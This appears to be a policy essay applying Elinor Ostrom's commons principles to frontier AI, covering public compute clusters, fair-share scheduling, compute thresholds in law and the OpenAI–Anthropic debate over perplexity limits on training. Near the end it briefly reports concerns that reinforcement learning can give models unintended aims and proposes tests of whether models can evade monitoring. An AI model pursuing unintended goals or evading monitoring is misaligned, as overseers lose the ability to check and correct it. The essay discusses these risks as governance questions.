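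The fourth trait weakens the transfer argument most. In Törbel, the people who overgrazed the alp went hungry afterwards, or at least their children did. Stern observes that the biggest users of global resources are seldom the people harmed most, who may live on another continent or not yet be born. Large users also have an incentive to resist limits, and Stern cites the role of some American coal and oil interests in opposing climate science. AI companies would also suffer in a worldwide disaster, but a company can lose only what it has, and the rest of the world has far more at stake.

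People can usually learn from experience how to manage a local commons. A pasture grows back within a human generation and behaves much the same from year to year. A farmer can understand it without scientific training and compare it with another in the next valley. Frontier AI offers almost none of these conditions for learning from large failures. Developers replace their models within months, so lessons from one may not apply to the next.

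The Community Data Science Collective points out in *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* that Ostrom's users were also patient, because their families would inherit the land. A company that needs to raise money this year has a shorter horizon than a family in Valais. This matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies sustain pacing more easily when they discount future profits less.

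Safety knowledge has fewer of the problems on Stern's list than risk does. In a 2021 article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, David Rozas and colleagues applied the six traits to large digital projects such as Wikipedia and Firefox. They set aside degradation, because copying software uses nothing up, and learning, because such communities develop ways to learn. The difficulties of scale, conflicting interests and cultural difference remained. A shared library of safety methods would face much the same problems.

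### Which principles survive at global scale

Stern then asked whether each of Ostrom's eight principles applies to reducing damage to global resources and limiting technological risks.

| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | Stern's change or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | The whole world uses the resource, although governments can still enforce agreements on their own territory |
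| Rules fit local conditions | Possibly | Someone must identify the conditions that matter and write enforceable rules for them |
| Users help change the rules | Yes | Include the whole range of people with an interest in the outcome |
| Monitors answer to the users | Yes | Monitors must be independent and answer to everyone affected |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Authority to punish is limited when the parties are far apart |
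| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes | The parties may share no political system, or even live in different centuries |
| Right to organise recognised | Yes | Authorities should delegate power and supply knowledge, but stop users from pushing costs onto others |
| Nested institutions | Yes | Lower levels need active help and ways to learn from one another |

Stern's one flat "no" may be too pessimistic for frontier AI. Stern was thinking of problems such as ocean acidification, where it is hopeless to set a boundary on who counts as a user. Frontier developers are few, and they need large numbers of chips that are easy to detect.

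Stern's version of the monitoring principle departs furthest from Ostrom's because it requires monitors to be independent of users. In Ostrom's cases, the monitors were often users themselves, like Valencia's irrigators. The largest users of a global resource are best placed to measure their own use, but they have an incentive to underreport it. Independent monitoring is also hard to achieve, because monitors often depend on those same users for money or information. These problems apply fully to AI developers, who know far more about their own models than outsiders do.

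Stern's change to the seventh principle also matters for AI. Stern would let users make their own rules only where they can't pass the damage to others. Otherwise, Stern expects higher authorities to restrict local freedom in some respects or create incentives to govern in the wider interest.

Stern adds four principles that small commons had less need of:

- Invest in science, since people can't monitor or punish what they don't understand. Some of the money should come from sources other than the users.
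- Combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation. When the science is uncertain, users are tempted to act on the most optimistic forecast, and interested parties read the evidence to suit themselves.
- Plan for institutions to change as knowledge improves.
- Use several types of institution together.

Stern concludes that Ostrom's principles have "considerable external validity" for global resources and new technologies, provided people modify them. This conclusion has less support than the original list. Ostrom compared lasting commons with failed ones, but Stern says too few global commons have succeeded to derive principles from them. The revised list is a careful argument about what ought to work, and most of its examples come from climate policy.

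### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies always know where the safety threshold is. Real developers don't, and experiments suggest that this uncertainty could be decisive. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play a game about avoiding a catastrophe, without telling them that it represented climate change.

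The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. A player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every member received 5 cents for each chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

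When everyone knows the threshold is 150, restraint is in each player's interest as long as the others cooperate. If all ten buy 15 chips, each finishes with €32.50, and if nobody buys any, each finishes with €16. A player who secretly buys 14 instead of 15 saves 95 cents but loses €15.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picks it after everyone has bought. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Adding the 5-cent payment, a player gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1, while the group gets back €2. Everyone would gain if they all bought 20 chips, but each player does better by leaving the expensive ones to the others, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma.

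The students behaved much as this predicts. With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the two failures a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten of those 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. None of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold avoided the catastrophe. Players in these groups proposed higher targets and pledged almost 16 chips each on average, but bought about eight.

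So cooperation collapsed when people were uncertain about what would trigger a disaster, but was unharmed when they were uncertain about how bad it would be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. With the same prices and a €15 loss, this should in theory happen when the range of possible tipping points is 15.8 chips wide. If the range is 10 chips wide, buying one more chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €1.50, which is more than the chip costs. If it is 20 wide, the reduction is only 75 cents.

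| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same groups and shouldn't count as a replication.

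Better science might narrow the uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this would help people cooperate, using 240 people at an Australian university in groups of six. Over ten rounds they paid into a common fund, and if the fund fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Most groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and groups given it still did not reliably reach the threshold.

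Tests for dangerous capabilities are the nearest thing AI has to such a warning. A test showing only that serious danger begins somewhere in the next few generations of models would probably be too vague to hold a voluntary pact together. The real situation is also harder than the game because nobody can tell an AI company that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a stated range. Players in the earlier threshold studies knew the odds, as *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes.

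In another respect the game was harsher than real life, because the players could talk only through proposals and pledges and could not inspect, fine or expel anyone. They had none of the institutions that Ostrom's villagers relied on, so their failure shows that fear of a catastrophe can't replace those institutions when the threshold is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion and cite *Governing the Commons* in support. Their example of what works is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

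## Shared research computers, the closest match

Ostrom counted mainframe computers among her common-pool resources, and their modern counterpart is the publicly funded cluster on which hundreds of research teams run AI jobs. Such a cluster closely resembles a canal. An hour of chip time that one team uses is unavailable to the others, and when too many teams want time at once, they have to wait. So a cluster has two of Stern's six traits that frontier AI lacks: its users deliberately take the limited resource, and they bear much of the harm from overuse themselves.

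### How the American programme allots time

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research. It mainly pools resources owned by others. University centres and government laboratories lend time on their computers, and companies contribute cloud time, software or access to their models. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to help turn the pilot into a lasting service. The money is for running the programme and supporting its users, not for buying supercomputers.

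Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out who may apply. A project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, usually a university or nonprofit, though a company may qualify. Foreign citizens may use most of the machines. The applicant writes a proposal of less than three pages and shows how much computing the work needs. One sample request is for a class of 150 students who each need a powerful chip for 10 hours a week over two weeks, which comes to 3,000 GPU hours. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU hour is one of them running for an hour.)

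At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds about a month apart. They consider whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start, and whether the project needs this hardware. A second committee matches the successful projects to particular machines and may change the size of their allocations. Applicants get a decision within three months. Newcomers who can't yet estimate their needs can ask for a start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes no more than two weeks to review.

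In return, teams must use their time within 12 months, make their research products openly available and report on their progress. NAIRR publishes the lead researchers' names and details of what they received. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot expected projects to finish in six months, with two short updates and a three-page final report.

Every organisation that supplies resources, including Anthropic and OpenAI, has a representative on the matching committee. Researchers who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay invisible to the other partners, which may matter to those studying these companies' products. Dahan and colleagues don't mention a committee seat for users.

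NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids that led to the San Diego award, requires the operator to convene a User Forum whose members elect their own chair and board. The forum is to be independent of the operator, but its members only swap advice and pass on feedback, with no say over who gets computing time. A management office inside NSF oversees the programme, a steering committee of federal agencies advises on its direction, and the companies meet in a forum they organise themselves.

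### How the European programme allots time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) pools publicly owned supercomputers across Europe. Since its founding law changed in 2024, it has been building "AI Factories", which each combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help people use it. Access through its calls for applications is free. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list 44 countries and territories, from Iceland to Tunisia, whose residents may apply for the European Union's share of time on machines acquired before 2020.

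There are several routes in. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* cover industry, and a presentation by EuroHPC JU (2026) adds the scientific routes.

| Route | Meant for | Size and length | How EuroHPC JU decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and beginners | Small | First come, first served, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies used to supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most 3 months | Within 4 working days |
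| Large Scale | Industrial AI projects | More than 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year | Two deadlines a month, then selection by an industrial innovation group |
| AI and data-intensive | Scientific projects | A fixed amount over 12 months | Peer review lasting 1 month |
| Extreme Scale | Scientific or other projects with exceptional needs | Very large, over 12 months | Two deadlines a year, then peer review lasting 6 months |

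Scrutiny rises with the size of the request. For the Playground, EuroHPC JU checks only that the applicant is eligible and the job is technically sound, which is sensible because a mistake would waste so little. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* allows four working days, still short but twice as long as for the Playground, to review larger requests from companies that already know how to use such machines. Industrial users as a group can have up to 30 per cent of the time that EuroHPC controls, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), and winners of certain European innovation awards get priority without further evaluation.

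Users generally promise to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the work, and file a final report. Neither the FAQs nor the NAIRR slides list a penalty for breaking these promises. Garrido-Merchán surveyed AI commons and found that most have only one sanction, excluding the offender.

A rule at NERSC, a supercomputer centre of the US Department of Energy, looks more like a graduated penalty. Projects that use too little of their time in the first three quarters of the year lose some of it to other projects. But falling behind schedule is not misconduct, and NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives the rule's purpose as keeping the machine busy and shortening the queues later in the year.

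### How fair-share scheduling works

An allocation limits how much a project may use in total, much as Törbel's winter-feed rule limited each family's cows. A separate program, the scheduler, starts jobs as chips become free and determines whose job runs first. Slurm, a common scheduler, has a fair-share rule that gives priority to groups that have recently used less than their share. Each computing centre chooses its own scheduler settings.

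Slurm first measures what each job takes. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives the default unit as one processor for one second. This can understate a job's use. On a machine with 16 processors and 64 gigabytes of memory, a job that takes one processor and all the memory leaves nothing useful for anyone else, yet by default it counts as using one processor. A centre can correct this by counting memory too. If a processor has a weight of 1 and a gigabyte has a weight of 0.25, a job with one processor and 60 gigabytes counts as 16, the same as a job that takes every processor and no memory. Use was easier to measure in Törbel, where officials only had to count cows.

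Next, Slurm discounts old use, which by default counts half as much after seven days. It then compares each group's portion of everyone's recent use with the share the centre has promised it. In the classic version of the rule, which SchedMD's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor* also gives for top-level accounts, the group's priority is

priority = 2^(−usage/share)

A group that has used nothing has a priority of 1, and one that has used exactly its share has a priority of 0.5. Suppose groups A and B are each entitled to half the computer time, but A has had 80% of it recently.

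| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recent usage | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Usage divided by share | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Priority | 2^(−1.6) ≈ 0.33 | 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76 |

B's next job therefore ranks higher on fair-share. Slurm multiplies the two numbers by a weight and adds points for other factors, such as how long a job has waited. In one of SchedMD's sample configurations, fair-share has a weight of 10,000, while waiting time, job size and the part of the machine requested have weights of 1,000 each. B leads by about 4,280 points on fair-share, and the other three factors can give A at most 3,000. With those settings, A's jobs stay behind B's in the ordinary queue until the balance of use between A and B changes.

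The balance can change quickly. Suppose A's 0.8 was 800 hours and B's 0.2 was 200. A week later, with the default discount, these count as 400 and 100. If A has run nothing since and B has just used another 300 hours, both stand at 400 hours and have a priority of 0.5.

Since release 19.05, Slurm has used a newer rule, Fair Tree, by default. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* divides each group's share by its usage and ranks the groups by the result. A gets 0.625 and B gets 2.5, so B still goes first. Arizona State University doesn't promise shares. In ASU's *Slurm Fairshare Score*, a user's score halves for every 10,000 processor hours (or the equivalent in other resources) and recovers as past use counts for less over time. Someone who uses 20,000 hours today drops to 0.25 and is back at 0.5 in a week.

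All of these rules are proportional in that a group's place in the queue depends on how its use compares with an agreed standard. Whether they meet Ostrom's second principle depends on where the shares come from. Equal shares give two departments a fair return on their contributions if each paid for half the cluster, but if an administrator simply assigned those shares, they divide the time evenly without rewarding any contribution.

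Fair-share resembles a graduated sanction in that it lowers a group's priority as the group uses more, but it does so even when no rule has been broken. Group A broke no rule, and may have taken 0.8 of the time only because B had nothing to run and the cluster would otherwise have stood idle. Slurm still runs A's jobs when no group with higher priority wants the chips. The formula also treats an honest heavy user the same as someone who lied in a proposal and used the same amount, so punishing the liar takes a separate rule and a person to apply it.

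A scheduler also removes most of the temptation that Ostrom's farmers faced. An irrigator in Castellón could open a gate out of turn, so the canals needed guards. A cluster user normally can't start a job until the scheduler allows it. The remaining policing is mostly about how people use their allotted time, for example whether a research team is doing paid work for a company, and a count of GPU hours won't reveal that. Rival AI developers have no common scheduler, so a limit on their training runs would have to work more like the rules on a canal.

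### The eight principles on a public cluster

Taken together, the two programmes meet some of the principles comfortably and barely attempt others.

| Principle | Is it there? | What the programmes do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Yes | Both say who is eligible, and every project has a limited amount of time |
| Rules fit local conditions; fair return for contributions | Half | Review and allocation fit the size of the job, but users contribute little to the machines |
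| Users help change the rules | Weak | NAIRR's elected forum can advise; EuroHPC's rules come from European law and its own access policy |
| Monitors answer to users | Half | Metering is good and users file reports, but to the programme and not to one another |
| Graduated sanctions | Little sign | Neither programme's introductory guidance gives a scale of penalties |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Unclear | NAIRR has a help desk and monthly office hours, which can solve problems but are not a court |
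| Right to organise recognised | In part | NSF requires an independent users' forum but gives it no rules to make |
| Nested institutions | Yes | National centres work within EuroHPC, and university centres within NAIRR |

Both programmes have changed their rules with experience. NAIRR projects and EuroHPC's AI and data-intensive projects can now last 12 months instead of six. Users may well have asked for this change, but they had no vote on it.

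Garrido-Merchán reaches a somewhat more favourable verdict, using a taxonomy that pairs the five resources behind AI with Ostrom's eight principles. It grades how far institutions have developed each of the 40 combinations, on a four-point scale from nascent to mature. It also describes ten typical kinds of institution, including the public compute programme, with NAIRR and EuroHPC as examples. These programmes are rated strong on monitoring, recognition of the right to organise, and nesting, but weak on users' say in the rules. Across all the kinds of AI commons in the taxonomy, graduated sanctions are the least developed principle.

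Garrido-Merchán assigned the grades by qualitative judgement and calls the grid "a map, not a measurement." Two of the high grades for public compute, monitoring and recognition, seem generous. The monitoring grade rests largely on the fact that computing is easy to measure, but Ostrom's principle also requires that monitors be users or answer to them. In Cox and colleagues' cases, that requirement was much more strongly linked with success than simply having monitors. The recognition grade seems generous because Ostrom meant that governments leave users' own rules alone, and here a government wrote the rules.

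The mark for nesting is easier to defend. EuroHPC has national centres under a European body, and NSF plans to connect NAIRR with a programme of state and regional computing hubs. NSF describes those hubs as partnerships that include state and local governments, so some decisions could move closer to the people using the machines. However, nesting had the weakest support in Cox's cases. The two features with the strongest support were accountable monitors and a fair return on contributions, and the public programmes largely lack both.

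Garrido-Merchán also argues that pooling one resource is not enough. If researchers share a cluster but one company ends up owning the model they trained on it, they have shared the work without changing who holds power. NAIRR guards against this by requiring open results. EuroHPC's general conditions contain no such requirement, and its industrial routes exist to help companies innovate, so some private ownership of results is intended. Garrido-Merchán goes further and claims that the AI commons that endure are those that pool several resources. That is a reasonable guess, but it's too early to know. NAIRR is less than three years old, and the youngest of Ostrom's lasting commons had survived for more than a century.

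### A commons or a public service

A sceptic could say that none of this makes a public cluster a commons, because taxpayers and companies provide the machines, officials write the rules, and an administrator can lock a user out. A public hospital also rations something scarce, and few people would call its patients a self-governing community. Garrido-Merchán's definition supports this objection because it excludes "top-down statutory command", and the paper accordingly classes NAIRR as a "state-anchored quasi-commons". EuroHPC fits the definition less well, since EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* traces its allocation of time to a regulation of the Council of the European Union.

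The power to exclude people is the weakest part of this objection, because Ostrom's first principle requires it. Törbel kept outsiders off the alp for centuries. The important question is who decides whom to exclude, and on what grounds. Public ownership doesn't rule out management by users either. The Sri Lankan state built the canals at Gal Oya, but farmers there came to manage their own channels, and the villagers of Jyalachitti came to manage the forest that officials handed over to them.

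A cluster could also give its researchers more say in how it is run. Garrido-Merchán suggests an elected board to allot computing time, or a council of the institutions whose researchers use the machine. Peer review already gives researchers some influence over one another's requests. NAIRR's User Forum could give them more if NSF let the forum's elected board make important decisions, such as how much time to reserve for beginners or what to do about a team that never files its report.

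Until then, the sceptic is mostly right. NAIRR and EuroHPC show that a public body can share AI computing among many users under clear rules, but not that the users could manage the sharing themselves. Self-management is the part of Ostrom's work that people hope to apply to AI companies.

Even an elected board would control only how computing time is divided, because the users depend on others for the machines. Researchers can't make their own chips the way farmers can clear their own canal. The newest federally supported machines on NAIRR's January 2026 list had a total of 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, while EuroHPC's planned AI Gigafactories are each supposed to have more than 100,000 advanced processors. The same NAIRR list marked the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

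## Who is inside the boundary, and how much each may do

Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, is meant to stop outsiders from taking what members conserve. Suppose the crews of ten fishing boats each leave 10 tonnes of fish in the sea so that the stock can recover, and boats from the next port then catch 90 of those 100 tonnes. The ten crews have given up 100 tonnes to save 10, and next year they will probably fish as hard as they can. A public cluster enforces its boundary by requiring a user account to run jobs, but fishers have no similar way to keep outsiders out.

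AI companies that slow down give outsiders a chance to win their customers. They may not remove the danger either, because an outsider could build the same model a little later. A pact among today's leaders would therefore delay a given danger by roughly the time outsiders need to catch up. The strongest outsiders are Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they trail the American leaders by some months. The delay could be longer than that, because followers learn a good deal from the leaders' products and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the usual worry that a careful company may leave the technology to authoritarian powers if it simply abstains.

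### Whom the law counts as a frontier developer

Legislators in Europe, California and New York have all set the boundary mainly by training compute, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the European threshold.

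| Law | Compute line | Company-size line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in this class because of its abilities or its reach. The Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

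California's law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold, including compute used in later stages of training. Companies that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Those below it have only lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. New York passed a law with a different definition in June 2025, then amended the law to follow California's closely.

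These boundaries are clear on paper, and a company can tell from its own records which side it is on, but it is less clear whether they are in the right place. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward. If that count includes every stage of training, most of Anthropic's new models that year used too little compute to be "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic is still a frontier developer there if it has trained one model above the threshold, but the duties that come with each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

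### What gets across the line

McCandlish's figure reflects a general trend. According to the research group Epoch AI, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Chips also get cheaper, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the two together cut the cost of a given capability about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in two years.

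Dangerous abilities then become available to developers who never cross a fixed compute threshold. Ball points out that the threshold also comes to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, because a training run that once marked the frontier becomes ordinary. He adds that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. California partly addresses these problems by requiring its technology department to review the definitions every year.

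Ball would regulate companies instead of models, because companies change more slowly. Developers alter a model's weights almost weekly, and a rule for the whole company would also cover models it uses only internally. Research on commons gives this idea some indirect support. In the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, success was linked much more strongly to clear membership than to clear boundaries around the resource. A list of member companies would also be short, but it would not stop outsiders from acquiring the same abilities.

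In distillation, a developer copies capabilities from a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This saves much of the cost of discovering how to build the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. To cover such models, New York's original bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

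Open weights make the boundary even more porous. Ball notes that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little compute, and that the developer usually can't see how people use the model. The developer also can't recall the copies. Even so, Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change.

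Outsiders are already winning customers. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. These examples show that customers would have alternatives if American AI developers slowed down. They are much weaker evidence of danger at the frontier, since a company that picks a cheap model to answer customers' questions doesn't need the most capable one.

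The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. The ban would put a boundary around buyers, which is easier than putting one around developers in Beijing. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly, but the chairs' proposal would still let most private companies choose a Chinese model.

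The other way to defend the boundary is to keep outsiders short of chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei backs three bills on chip controls and argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Export controls would make a slowdown safer for its members by lengthening the time outsiders need to catch up. They don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and outsiders can do more with the same chips every year as training becomes more efficient.

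### Gear, season and catch

Once a group has settled who belongs, it still has to decide how much each member may do. Ostrom's second principle, as Garrido-Merchán restates it for AI, concerns rules that restrict time, place, technology and quantity. Fishing communities, which use all of these, may ban fine-meshed nets, close the fishery during spawning, or limit the catch. Governments and companies have proposed rough equivalents of these three rules for AI.

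| Fishing rule | AI counterpart | What it limits | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear | Compute thresholds | The size of a training run, by attaching duties to large ones | Get more from each operation |
| Closed season | A wait of 60 to 90 days | How soon a new model can help build the next | Prepare during the wait and rush afterwards |
| Catch quota | A limit on perplexity | How well a model predicts text | Improve the model in later training |

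The existing compute thresholds are weak gear rules, because none of the three laws forbids a large training run. They resemble a rule that boats over a certain length must carry a logbook. Better training algorithms let developers get more capability from less compute, just as better sonar lets a skipper catch more from a shorter boat, and these algorithms have been improving very quickly.

Amodei's closed season targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same faster. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it in AI research. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

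The length of the wait limits how often the loop can repeat. If each model must wait 90 days before contributing to its successor, a company can complete at most about four cycles in a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower, and a two-week wait may make little difference today. It would matter more if AI shortened the rest of the cycle to a few weeks. The older model can keep working during the wait, so research would slow but not stop.

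A company acting alone has a good reason to choose 14 days over 90, since its rivals don't have to wait at all. Anthropic may have had other reasons, but the gap is what one would expect from Ostrom's account of boundaries.

Alaska's halibut fishery shows a problem with closed seasons. By the early 1990s, boats caught the year's limit so quickly that the season in the main grounds lasted only a few days. Crews raced one another, sometimes in dangerous weather, until the government gave each owner a separate quota in 1995. An AI company could likewise spend its 90-day wait preparing experiments and chips, then run everything at once on day 91, which would undo some of the delay. The best argument for the wait is probably that it would still give people time to test the model before it started changing its successor.

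### Perplexity as a quota

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of limits, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would need safeguards in place before each step up. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for eight days earlier.

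Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, with lower values meaning better predictions. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Suppose it reads a three-token phrase and, before seeing each token, gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, the same as if each had been 1/4. The model's perplexity on the phrase is therefore 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

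Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent, since anyone who can predict a text well can store it in less space. Pachocki argues that progress in this one skill drives most of what look like separate advances in AI.

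overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms for each token, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability is about 50 per cent, without knowing what they will be.

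This measure has an advantage over compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who prefers it because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can stay below a compute threshold, but the model's better predictions will still lower its loss.

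Every AI company could have the same perplexity limit for each model it trains, so companies wouldn't have to fight over how to divide a total, as fishing boats do with a catch quota. A uniform limit suits a danger that depends on the most capable company, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity figures. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2. They predict the word equally well, but the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring per character on a shared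 set of texts would remove this difference.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return for OpenAI's and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. Faisal gives figures that Kaplan took from OpenAI's models, and those models' scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

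| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of ability, but that a model with a high loss may have that ability too.

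Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to evade. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one, and honest companies could disagree about which changes count as cheating.

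The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning. Fishery managers see a similar shift when they limit the length of boats and owners build them wider. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to give models aims that their developers did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which models learn, and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents.

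The first objection is the best supported. It rules out using loss as the only limit, which OpenAI had not proposed. The two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki's limits would rest on perplexity "and other measurements", and Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the idea's difficulties. Kaplan would add a score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

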